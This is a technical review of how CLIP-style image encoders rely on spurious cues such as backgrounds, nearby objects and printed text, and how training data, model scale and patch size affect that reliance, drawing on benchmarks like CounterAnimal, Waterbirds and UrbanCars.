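The easy and hard groups contain different photographs, so the background may not be the only cause of the gap. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tests this by outlining the animal with a segmentation model, painting everything else grey, and enlarging the cut-out to fill the frame. If the background caused the whole gap, this should close it. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The paper also tests AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the outline as an extra input channel alongside the full image, including the background. Its gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

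More than half of the gap remains even with the background painted over. The 6.5 points that disappeared may overstate the role of the background, because enlarging the cut-out also makes small animals bigger. The remaining gap was measured using the correct label to pick the best cut-out. That label would not be available in practice, but picking the cut-out without it gave nearly the same gap, 8.8 points.

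*Concept Regions Matter*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, gives background a much smaller role. Its method tries to work out which part of the picture was responsible for each wrong answer:

1. It groups the image's patches into seven clusters with similar vectors, such as fur, water or sky.
2. It blocks the encoder's attention to one cluster at a time and measures how far the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity without cluster $k$, the importance of the cluster is
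$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$
3. It compares the resulting map with an outline of the object and counts the error as background-driven if the important regions overlap mainly with the background.

The quality of the maps stays stable between 3 and 10 clusters. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the method classifies about 6.7% of the errors on CounterAnimal as background-driven (6.23% in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group). Another 60.4% are confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar mistaken for a cheetah.

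The 6.7% is a share of the model's errors, not of all photographs. The model misclassifies 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, so background-driven errors affect about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. This 1.4-point difference is only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in overall error rate between the two groups.

That is probably too low. The method measures what raised the similarity to the wrong class, not what made the wrong class score higher than the right one. Suppose a polar bear on grass gets the label "brown bear". Most of its similarity to "brown bear" comes from the animal, so the method would count this as a confusion between similar species, even if the image would have been labeled correctly without the grass. The masking experiment would detect such a case. Together, the two results suggest that background explains between a tenth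 and two fifths of the gap, though they come from different encoders.

### Changing the background and little else

*Concept Regions Matter* also introduces COVAR, a benchmark that varies one thing at a time. The researchers took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras, submarines and stoves, and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a railway track, a living room and a snowy landscape. They then made 11 altered versions of each of the resulting 33,000 images by changing the object's size or viewpoint, or by flipping, rotating, shifting or cropping the picture, bringing the total to 396,000.

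ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy barely fell for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for three. Editing errors may account for part of the drop, since an edited zebra may not look quite like a real one.

The table shows accuracy and the share of errors the method attributes to the background, first for the new backgrounds and then for versions with a smaller object.

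| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Background share | Accuracy, small objects | Background share, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 31.0% | 33.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 32.6% | 30.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
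| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |

For the three LAION-2B models, the share of errors driven by backgrounds stays roughly flat as the model grows, at 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8%. Background-driven errors also stay roughly flat as a fraction of all images, at 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models have learned to ignore backgrounds. It fits better with the constant ratio of errors on CounterAnimal, where the larger models improved on both groups at once.

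The paper attributes lower background reliance to curated data, but the evidence is weak. Among ViT-L/14 models on the new backgrounds, the share is 15.7% with DataComp or DFN data, 16.9% with LAION-2B and 17.1% with OpenAI's data. On small objects, the DataComp model does better than the LAION model, but OpenAI's model (30.1%) does as well as DataComp's.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee less reliance on the background either. A model from Google's SigLIP 2 family of CLIP-like encoders, trained on WebLI, reached 63.3% accuracy on the new backgrounds, more than any model in the table, but 25.3% of its errors were background-driven.

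### Small objects and large patches

An image generator made objects smaller by painting more scenery around the original picture, up to eight times its size. This roughly halved accuracy and doubled the background share for most models. In one example, a model labeled an African elephant near a railway track a "freight car" once the elephant was small enough. Changing the viewpoint also reduced accuracy a lot, but didn't increase background-driven errors much.

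Larger patches make the problem with small objects worse. An animal 56 pixels wide covers about 12 patches of 16 pixels wide, but only about 3 of 32 pixels wide, and some of those will also contain background. With DataComp data, the background accounts for 50.7% of ViT-B/32's small-object errors by this measure, compared with 30.5% of ViT-B/16's. On objects of ordinary size, the two models are equally accurate, but the background accounts for 23.6% of ViT-B/32's errors and 14.2% of ViT-B/16's. Image resolution can't explain the difference, because ViT-B/32 received slightly larger images (256 pixels wide, not 224), which should have helped it.

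*Concept Regions Matter* describes the benefit of small patches as consistent, but its own results include an exception. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has a slightly lower background share than its ViT-B/16 on ordinary objects (14.0% against 15.6%), and has the higher share, as expected, only on small objects (38.2% against 33.9%). Still, the DataComp comparison shows a larger effect than any step in model size on LAION-2B.

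### Waterbirds

Waterbirds avoids one weakness of CounterAnimal. Its images are cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land and water, so the birds on one background should be no harder to recognise than those on the other. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, removing the background eliminated most of the worst-group errors, raising worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and from 72.9% to 92.5% for the ResNet-50 version.

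The larger model started out ahead, but the two differ in architecture as well as size. Comparing results across papers doesn't help, because the figures vary too much. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies between 34.6% and 52.5% for four CLIP vision transformers, with the lowest for ViT-B/32 on land birds over water. The gap between papers is 30 points or more, which is larger than any plausible effect of scale. Differences in prompts and the models' training data may be responsible.

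The largest improvement came from a change in how the encoder combines its patches. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* trained its own CLIP model and a modified version, CLIPpy, both with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. An ordinary CLIP transformer collects information from the whole picture in one summary token. CLIPpy instead takes each feature's highest value across all patches, and it starts from pretrained image and text encoders.

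| Model and bird | Usual background | Opposite background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, water birds | 80.2% | 48.1% | 32.1 |
| CLIP, land birds | 71.7% | 38.8% | 32.9 |
| CLIPpy, water birds | 76.9% | 74.9% | 2.0 |
| CLIPpy, land birds | 84.1% | 80.0% | 4.1 |

The researchers suggest that taking the maximum makes each training step adjust the features at one location, which pushes the model towards the object shared by pictures with similar captions. CLIPpy's ImageNet accuracy is about a point lower than the matching CLIP model's, so the gain doesn't come from better recognition in general. However, few others seem to have adopted the design, and a test with two kinds of bird is a narrow basis for recommending it.

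### The same biases in 89 models

CounterAnimal and Waterbirds cover only backgrounds that somebody thought to label. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) searched for spurious features across all of ImageNet. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to images, because such networks have features that are easier to interpret. For each class, they took the five features that contributed most to the prediction. People then looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly and judged whether the feature was part of the object. Of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes.

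The researchers could then score how strongly the spurious features of class $c$ appear in any image $x$:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x,c)=\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over images of class $c$. Otters in rippling water score high and otters on land score low. A model's spurious gap for a class is its accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation images minus its accuracy on the ten lowest.

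All 89 models tested did worse on the low-scoring images, by 10 to 30 points on average. The models also had trouble with the same classes. Across pairs of models, the class-by-class gaps had a mean correlation of $r=0.69$, and the gaps varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between models. The researchers conclude that a model's training data matters far more than its training method.

The result supports the first half of that claim less directly than the second. Nearly all the models learned from ImageNet, so the study varied architecture and training method while holding the data almost constant. It shows that changing the model leaves most of the bias in place, but it doesn't show how different data would affect the bias. Some of the correlation may also arise because a picture of an otter in an unusual setting is hard for any model.

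The few CLIP models in the study are the exception, but the paper contradicts itself about them. The introduction lists CLIP as the *most* biased, while the results section describes it as unusually robust. The results section's description agrees with CounterAnimal-I, where CLIP also did comparatively well on backgrounds selected using an ImageNet model.

About 16% of the classes had negative gaps, meaning accuracy was lower on images with the strongest spurious features. For "car wheel", it was 54.2 points lower because those images showed most of a car and the models answered with a type of car. A context that usually accompanies an object can therefore also lead a model to name something else in the picture.

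In a final experiment, the researchers retrained only the last layer of five models, using the 100 lowest-scoring training images from each of the 357 classes. The spurious gap fell by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap.

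## Several spurious cues at once: a comparison of 194 models

CounterAnimal and Waterbirds each test one spurious cue, the background. Most photographs contain several, and a model that does not rely on one may still rely on another. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models, trained on 24 datasets, on images with one or two misleading cues. With two cues, larger models did no better than smaller ones, but models trained on more data did better. The CounterAnimal results had suggested instead that larger models help and that more data of the same kind does little. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the result for model size is very noisy and the result for data size depends heavily on datasets smaller than any in the main CounterAnimal comparison.

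### One cue and two cues

The single-cue test uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The model predicts whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Of the four combinations of hair color and gender, blond men are the rarest and usually the group on which models do worst.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) assembled the two-cue test, UrbanCars, from cut-outs. Each image has a car in the centre, another object to its right and a scene behind them. The model has to name the type of car, urban or country, and ignore the rest. The supplement to the conference version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), lists what the images contain. Urban cars include sedans and hatchbacks, and country cars include pickups and vans. The scene is either urban, such as an alley, or rural, such as a forest road. The object is either a farm animal or street furniture,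 such as a fire hydrant or stop sign. With two types each of car, scene and object, there are eight groups of images.

Classifiers trained on UrbanCars show why all eight are useful. In the training set, the scene matches the car in 95% of images, and the object independently matches it in 95%. The scene and object both conflict with the car in only 0.25% of images, or about 20 out of 8,000. The table shows how far a ResNet-50's accuracy on each kind of conflict falls below its average accuracy on data like the training set. The last column is from a replication in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026).

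| What conflicts with the car | Share of training images | Gap, original | Gap, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene only | 4.75% | −15.3 | −8.3 |
| Object only | 4.75% | −11.2 | −10.1 |
| Scene and object | 0.25% | −69.2 | −61.4 |

When both cues conflict with the right answer, accuracy falls by far more than the sum of the drops from each cue alone. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the car contributes 2 units of evidence for the right answer, and the scene and the object contribute 1.5 units each, for or against. If only the scene conflicts, the total is 2 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the model is still right. If both conflict, the total is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the model is wrong. A test that varies only the scene would miss most of the model's dependence on these cues.

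Reducing one dependency can also make another worse. Li and colleagues tried JTT, which gives extra weight to training images that a first model got wrong. One version cut the gap for the object from 11.2 to 5.3 points but widened the gap for the scene from 15.3 to 23.3.

Cues don't always add up this way. *MiMu* (2025) tested transformers on ImageNet pictures with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both, and accuracy with both was often between the accuracies with each alone. It also notes that the added objects in UrbanCars have a fixed size and position, which is rarely true of objects in photographs.

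Sarridis and colleagues used zero-shot classification and didn't train any models on UrbanCars, so its 95% correlations don't affect their results. They measured whether the models had already learned from web data to associate pickups with cows and dirt roads.

### What predicts worst-group accuracy

The study's main statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the models once by size, say, and once by accuracy, and compares the two rankings. Without ties, the formula is

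$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scale | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Data scale | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Image width | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Patch size | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
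| Number of image tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Model scale goes from one of the best predictors to the worst. ImageNet accuracy also predicts performance on UrbanCars poorly, with a correlation of 0.27. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% have worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

Sarridis and colleagues attribute the decline from left to right to the number of spurious cues. But CelebA and UrbanCars also differ in most other ways, since CelebA shows faces in close-up and UrbanCars shows cars pasted into scenes. A fairer test would use UrbanCars for both the single-cue and multiple-cue conditions. *ExMap* (2024) shows one way to do this. It merges the eight groups into four, each defined by the class and one cue, either the scene or the object.

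### The matched comparisons

Sarridis and colleagues isolated model scale using 11 matched groups, which give 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. On average, the larger model scored 2.63 points higher on ImageNet, and it did better in 25 of the comparisons. Its worst-group accuracy was on average 0.56 points lower on CelebA and 4.22 points lower on UrbanCars, where it did better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and the same in one.

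The average hides enormous swings. These are seven of the 11 groups of models behind it:

| Family and training data | Image width | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy, smallest to largest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 256 | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 |
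| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 384 | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 | 224 | 46.1, 52.0 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 | 378 | 76.8, 31.2 |

The 26 comparisons are all the pairs within the 11 groups, so they aren't independent. The LAION-2B series accounts for six of them, and its one weak model, ViT-H/14, appears in three. The differences have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so even if they were independent, their average would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, more than the 4.22-point loss.

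Most of the loss also comes from models trained on Google's WebLI data. The nine WebLI pairs lose 14.9 points on average, while the other 17 gain 1.5. In all five WebLI groups, the largest model does worse than the smallest. In the other six groups, the largest model does better by 6 to 8 points in four, the same in one, and worse by 46 points in one. So the larger SigLIP models may have a real problem, but these figures don't show that larger models in general are worse at resisting several spurious cues at once.

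### Why the scores are unstable

Sampling error explains some of the variation. Most of the published scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which implies 125 test images per group. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is too small to explain a drop of 24 points between neighbouring models or the results for image width. With wider images, the smaller MetaCLIP 2 model gains 31 points and the larger one loses 21.

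A likelier cause is that the task has only two answers. Suppose a model gives each image a "country" score, and the scores within a group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Country cars score on average 1 unit above the cut-off, and two misleading cues together lower this average to 0.5. Accuracy on that group is then $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%. If a change in prompts lowers every score by 0.5, accuracy falls to $\Phi(0)$, or 50%. The model relies on the scene and the object as much as before, but its worst-group accuracy is 19 points lower.

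The prompts could penalise models that know more about cars. For country cars they mention a truck, a jeep and a pickup, but only about a third of the 68 car models in the country class are pickups or Jeeps. Most of the rest are SUVs, vans and minivans. A model that can tell a minivan from a pickup may therefore be less likely to give the answer scored as correct. The study doesn't test this.

The study also tested the 80 prompt templates normally used for ImageNet. With these, the correlation between model scale and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The study marks a correlation of the same size, for image width, as statistically significant. The correlation for data scale rose from 0.41 to 0.49. Data scale still predicts robustness better, but the claim that model scale is irrelevant depends on the prompts.

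The pasted images are another weakness, because a cow at a fixed size beside a car looks unlike most web photographs. The cars are still recognisable, since the best method in *Peel, Don't Whack* trained a ResNet-50 to a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%.

### The object matters more than the scene

Sarridis and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for images with different conflicts:

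| What conflicts with the car | Model scale | Data scale |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Scene | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Scene and object | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They conclude that larger models get better at using context, which helps when the context is right but becomes unreliable when several cues are wrong. The table only partly supports this, because the correlation between model scale and accuracy stays positive throughout, even on the conflicting images.

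The decline also depends on which cues conflict, as well as how many. A conflicting scene barely changes the correlation with model scale, while a conflicting object halves it. The scene result fits CounterAnimal, where the background was the only cue under study and larger models did better. Perhaps larger models are better at recognising the small cow beside the car, and the cow then has more influence on their answers. This is a guess, and testing it would require swapping only the object and measuring how each model's answer changes.

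Li and colleagues designed UrbanCars for this kind of comparison. They proposed the three separate gaps because, they warned, worst-group accuracy alone doesn't capture how a model handles several cues. Reporting those gaps for all 194 models would show whether the larger ones depend more on the object.

Patch size may also matter. The frame around the added object is a quarter of the image's width, so in an image 224 pixels wide it spans three and a half 16-pixel patches, or less than two 32-pixel ones. In seven matched comparisons on UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 6.8 points lower on average with 32-pixel patches than with 16-pixel ones. It was lower in six of the seven, and the differences ranged from a loss of 21.6 points to a gain of 9.2. On CelebA, where the face is large, the bigger patches did slightly better.

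### Data size and curation

The correlation with data scale covers datasets from 13 million to 12.8 billion pairs. Averages for some of them are below. The models trained on each dataset differ in size and architecture, so small differences between the averages mean little.

| Training set | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, 13 million | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool, 128 million | 23.8% | 40.7% |
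| CommonPool, 1 billion | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool, 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 60.8% |
| LAION-400M | 67.4% | 60.3% |
| LAION-2B | 71.8% | 62.2% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 75.0% | 54.1% |
| DataComp-1B | 77.3% | 62.0% |
| DFN-2B | 79.9% | 62.8% |
| DFN-5B | 83.4% | 77.0% |
| DFNDR-2B | 78.4% | 78.7% |

In the CommonPool series, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rises by about 20 points with each increase in dataset size up to 1 billion pairs, then stops rising. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B adds only 1.9 points. The models trained on the smallest CommonPool dataset barely work, even on ImageNet. Larger datasets usually also come with longer training, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

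Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing the 25-point gap between DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B, which are similar in size, to curation alone. DFN-2B is also curated, yet it scores 16 points below DFNDR-2B and about the same as LAION-2B. DFNDR adds "dataset reinforcement", which trains the model partly on the outputs of other models, and this or the architecture could account for much of the gap. CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the study describes as unfiltered, was probably filtered too. The MetaCLIP project released models trained on 2.5 billion balanced pairs from Common Crawl, and these appear to be the same models.

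There is better evidence for curation in general. When Sarridis and colleagues compared datasets within seven groups of similar models, curated and larger datasets tended to do better. DFN-5B also does well on all three tests. But curation doesn't always help. DataComp-1B's average on UrbanCars is no higher than that of the unfiltered CommonPool of the same size.

### Comparison with CounterAnimal

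| | CounterAnimal | Sarridis and colleagues' use of UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Photographs of animals | Cars and objects pasted onto scenes |
| Misleading cues | Background | Background and nearby object |
| Possible answers | 1,000 | 2 |
| Measure | Accuracy lost | Accuracy in the worst group |
| Data sizes | Mainly 400 million to 2 billion | 13 million to 12.8 billion |

The studies disagree about data mostly because they compared different ranges of dataset size. Wang and colleagues found little difference between LAION-400M and LAION-2B, and the UrbanCars averages for those two datasets also differ little. The benefit that Sarridis and colleagues found is clearest below 1 billion pairs, where extra data also turns a poor model into a competent one.

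The disagreement about model size is harder to settle, but it is smaller when we compare the same models. Both studies tested the LAION-2B series from ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14. The largest model in the series has the smallest accuracy drop on CounterAnimal and the highest worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The results differ mainly for ViT-H/14, which does well on CounterAnimal and very badly on UrbanCars.

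Results that don't depend on a cut-off agree with those from CounterAnimal. Dreyer and colleagues collected over 220 cases where a CLIP model confuses an ImageNet class with something else, such as a spurious visual cue or a word in the image. They measured the probability that a true member of the class scores higher than a look-alike, and larger models consistently did better. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this probability, so the measure avoids the problem with the two-answer task.

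Neither study establishes how much larger models rely on spurious cues. Some of their advantage on CounterAnimal could come from better recognition of species, and *Concept Regions Matter* found no clear decrease in the share of background-driven errors as the LAION-2B models got larger. The UrbanCars results are a good reason not to choose a model by its size or ImageNet score when several cues may mislead it. A SigLIP model of intermediate size was the strongest on both bias tests, with worst-group accuracies of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Because the scores are so unstable, anyone choosing a model would benefit from testing it with their own prompts and images.

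### Objects reported because their companions are present

A nearby object can also make a model report something that isn't there. Generative vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model that answers in text, provide a direct test. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asks such models whether an object is present in images that contain only its usual context. Before any correction, the tested model wrongly answered yes this often:

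| Image without the object | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Object masked out, background left | 61.2% |
| Object removed and the gap painted in | 64.8% |
| Different image with typical companions or setting | 56.0% |

Masking out an object can reveal its outline, and painting over it can leave traces. The last row avoids both problems, but the rate is still over half. However, these images are deliberately difficult. On Causal-HalBench, another test with altered images, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters reported absent objects at rates of 7% to 13%. These models are too similar in size to show an effect of scale.

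The researchers then trained the model to stop giving such answers while preserving its correct ones. They updated the language model and the layers connecting it to the image encoder, but left the encoder unchanged. Wrong answers fell to between 12% and 23%. On POPE, a separate test of whether objects are present, the best version of LLaVA-1.6-7B still answered yes to 48% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 67.2% to 98.1%, so it hadn't simply learned to say no to everything. The unchanged encoder's output must therefore have contained much of the information needed to tell that an object was missing, even though the original model often relied on the context instead.

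## How image encoders learn to read text

CLIP models learn to read without being given that task, because words printed in an image often appear in its caption. Captions for book covers, posters and packaged goods, for example, tend to repeat the title or brand. A printed word is therefore often a stronger clue to the caption than an object in the picture.

A rough calculation shows how much reading can help. Suppose 300 of the 32,768 captions in a batch are about books. A model that recognises a book cover but can't read it must spread its probability over all 300, so its loss for choosing that picture's caption is $\ln 300$, or about 5.7. If reading one word of the title narrows the choice to three captions, the loss falls to about 1.1.

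*Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study from Apple, found the same advantage in real training. CLIP models trained on ordinary web data had a clearly lower loss on batches from the full dataset than on batches of images without text, while models trained without legible text had a higher loss on the full-dataset batches than on the text-free ones.

### How often captions repeat the words in the picture

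Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition model on 1.99 billion pairs from LAION-2B. It found text in 54.6% of the images. If $C$ is the set of words in a caption and $O$ the set of words the recognition model finds in the image, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|C\cap O|}{|C|}$$

Over the whole dataset this was 15.4% for exact matches and 30.5% when near matches also counted, to allow for recognition errors. The paper's headline figure of about 30% is the looser one. (Its introduction also puts the share of captions with at least one matching word above 90%, but its own counts give 61% of the images that contain text, or a third of all images.)

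In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand and found similar results. In about 40% of the pairs, text in the image matched the caption. In half of those, nothing else in the image matched it.

LAION's filter probably raised these figures, because it kept pairs that OpenAI's CLIP, which could already read, scored as similar. Lin and colleagues painted over the text in LAION images and measured the similarity to the caption again. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297, while painting over areas chosen without regard to the text lowered it only to 0.326. CLIP usually multiplies similarities by 100, so the difference of 0.029 changes the odds between two captions about 17-fold.

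Conceptual 12M, which was filtered by rules rather than CLIP scores, has text in 37% of its images and an exact overlap of only 6.2%. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

### Training with more or less text

To find out what models learn from this overlap, Lin and colleagues trained them on subsets of LAION-2B with 3 million pairs each. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model with a ViT-B encoder and two retrieval scores for BLIP, a related image-text model that they fine-tuned for each task. Each retrieval score is the share of captions for which BLIP ranked the right image first. COCO captions describe ordinary scenes, while TextCaps captions require reading the text in the image.

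| Training images | ImageNet | COCO | TextCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.1% | 48.9% | 56.3% |
| Without text | 16.2% | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| With text | 5.2% | 42.9% | 70.1% |
| With text, but no caption word in the image | 13.2% | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| With text, and every caption word in the image | 1.3% | 33.6% | 61.8% |

The model in the fourth row was trained only on images that contain text, yet it recognises objects as well as one trained on random images and reads much worse than one trained on all kinds of images with text. Text in an image has little effect by itself. When the caption repeats it, the model reads better but recognises objects less well. More overlap between caption and image text doesn't always improve reading, though, as the last row shows. Lin and colleagues suspect that captions with complete overlap are too short to teach much.

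Training on images that contain text still reduced object recognition at 12 million pairs. ImageNet accuracy was 37.0% when the training images had no text, 31.4% when they were chosen at random and 12.9% when they all contained text. These datasets are tiny, and a larger one with the same mixture would also contain far more pictures of objects without text.

### Written words inside the encoder

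Researchers knew that CLIP could read before they had measured this ability. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed it first, according to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). The study examined the images that most strongly activate individual neurons in a large ResNet version of CLIP. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI's summary compares this neuron to one in a human patient that responded to both pictures of the actress Halle Berry and her written name.

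Another neuron responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by using such strings. For this neuron, at least, the written symbol and the object were partly interchangeable. But single neurons don't fully explain the model. For example, the researchers found no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognize photographs taken there.

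Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, asked whether CLIP's ability to read could be separated from its ability to recognize objects. They first matched photographs to pictures of written class names, using only the image encoder of ViT-B/32. It chose the correct class from ImageNet's 1,000 in 10.6% of cases, about a hundred times better than chance but far below the model's normal accuracy. So the encoder gives a written word and the object it names somewhat similar representations.

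The encoder also reads strings that have no meaning. Given a picture of a random string of letters, CLIP picked the matching text from 20,000 candidates 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. It can hardly have memorised these strings as whole words, so it must recognise letters or groups of letters.

Materzyńska and colleagues then trained a matrix $W$ to project CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors onto fewer dimensions. To suppress reading, they minimised a loss of the form

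$$L_{\text{forget}}=L_{\text{object}}-L_{\text{word}}+\gamma\,\|I-WW^\top\|$$

where $L_{\text{object}}$ is low when images and texts about the same object match, and $L_{\text{word}}$ is low when images and texts with the same written word match. The last term keeps the chosen directions perpendicular, so that the projection drops dimensions without distorting the rest. To isolate reading, they reversed the signs of the first two terms.

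| Test | Original CLIP | Reading suppressed | Reading isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 56.7% | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| The same with a written string added | 33.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Pictures of real words | 76.3% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Pictures of nonsense strings | 61.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% |

The encoder's ability to read fits into 64 dimensions, which carry almost no information about ImageNet objects. Suppressing this ability lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by 6 points. Even then, adding a string to an image lowers accuracy by 10 points, perhaps partly because the string covers some of the object. The separation between reading and object recognition is better described as partial, though the paper calls it clean.

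### Reading ability and scale

The first CLIP models read words much better than digits. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the best model identified 90.0% of cropped photographs of words zero-shot, but only 51.0% of house numbers. The researchers also turned sentences from film reviews into images and trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative ones. The classifier was right 80.5% of the time, about as often as a simple language model that received the actual text. The best of 56 other image models reached 59.0%.

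Materzyńska and colleagues measured 69.4% for ViT-B/32 on what appears to be the same test of cropped words, 20 points below the best model. That model, a ViT-L/14, is larger, but it also divides a 336-pixel image into 576 patches, compared with 49 for ViT-B/32. Fine detail matters a great deal for reading small letters, so we can't attribute the difference to parameter count alone.

Image encoders also seem to read better when trained on more web data. Lin and colleagues rendered single words on blank backgrounds and measured how similar each model's embedding of the picture was to its embedding of the word. The average similarity was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for a model trained on LAION-2B. Among models trained on unfiltered DataComp pools, the average rose from 0.268 at 128 million pairs to 0.338 at 1.28 billion. This is weak evidence, because some models give higher similarities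 to all pairs, and these averages aren't compared with the similarities between pictures and the wrong words.

The best evidence on scale comes from encoders trained without captions. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained encoders with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the images from a MetaCLIP dataset of 2 billion image-caption pairs, using DINOv2, a method that learns by comparing altered views of the same image. They then froze each encoder, connected it to a language model and trained the language model to answer questions about images. Four of their tests require reading text, documents or charts.

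Scores on these tests rose by a roughly constant amount each time the caption-free encoder doubled in size, while those of CLIP models trained on the same data mostly levelled off after 3 billion parameters. Reading was the only one of four abilities that kept improving as the 7-billion-parameter encoder went from 1 billion to 8 billion images seen, and by the end the encoder had caught up with CLIP on reading. The dataset has only 2 billion images, so most of the additional training used repeated images rather than new ones.

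An encoder can presumably learn to read text without captions because it only has to preserve the shapes of letters, and the language model later learns which words they spell. Captions still influenced the result indirectly, since MetaCLIP uses them to choose its images.

The choice of images mattered as much as scale. Fan and colleagues compared four encoders with 2 billion parameters, one CLIP model and three trained without captions, each for 2 billion views:

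| Training images | Captions | Reading and charts |
|---|---|---|
| All | Yes (CLIP) | 36.1 |
| All | No | 26.8 |
| The 50.3% that contain text | No | 33.2 |
| The 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | No | 40.4 |

The last encoder was trained on only about 26 million different images, each used roughly 77 times, and it read text better than CLIP. But most of the gain was on charts and documents. On questions about text in everyday photographs, its score rose only from 49.2 to 52.8, about level with CLIP's 52.6.

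Captions do help at smaller scales. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP with DINO, an earlier version of DINOv2, after training both on the same 10 million images with the same ViT-B/16 architecture. When each encoder was connected to a language model, CLIP scored 47.5% on questions about written words and DINO scored 40.0%. Both scored about 33% on documents and charts. The two studies are consistent if captions help a model learn to read words quickly, and a model trained without them needs more parameters, more training or more text in its images to catch up.

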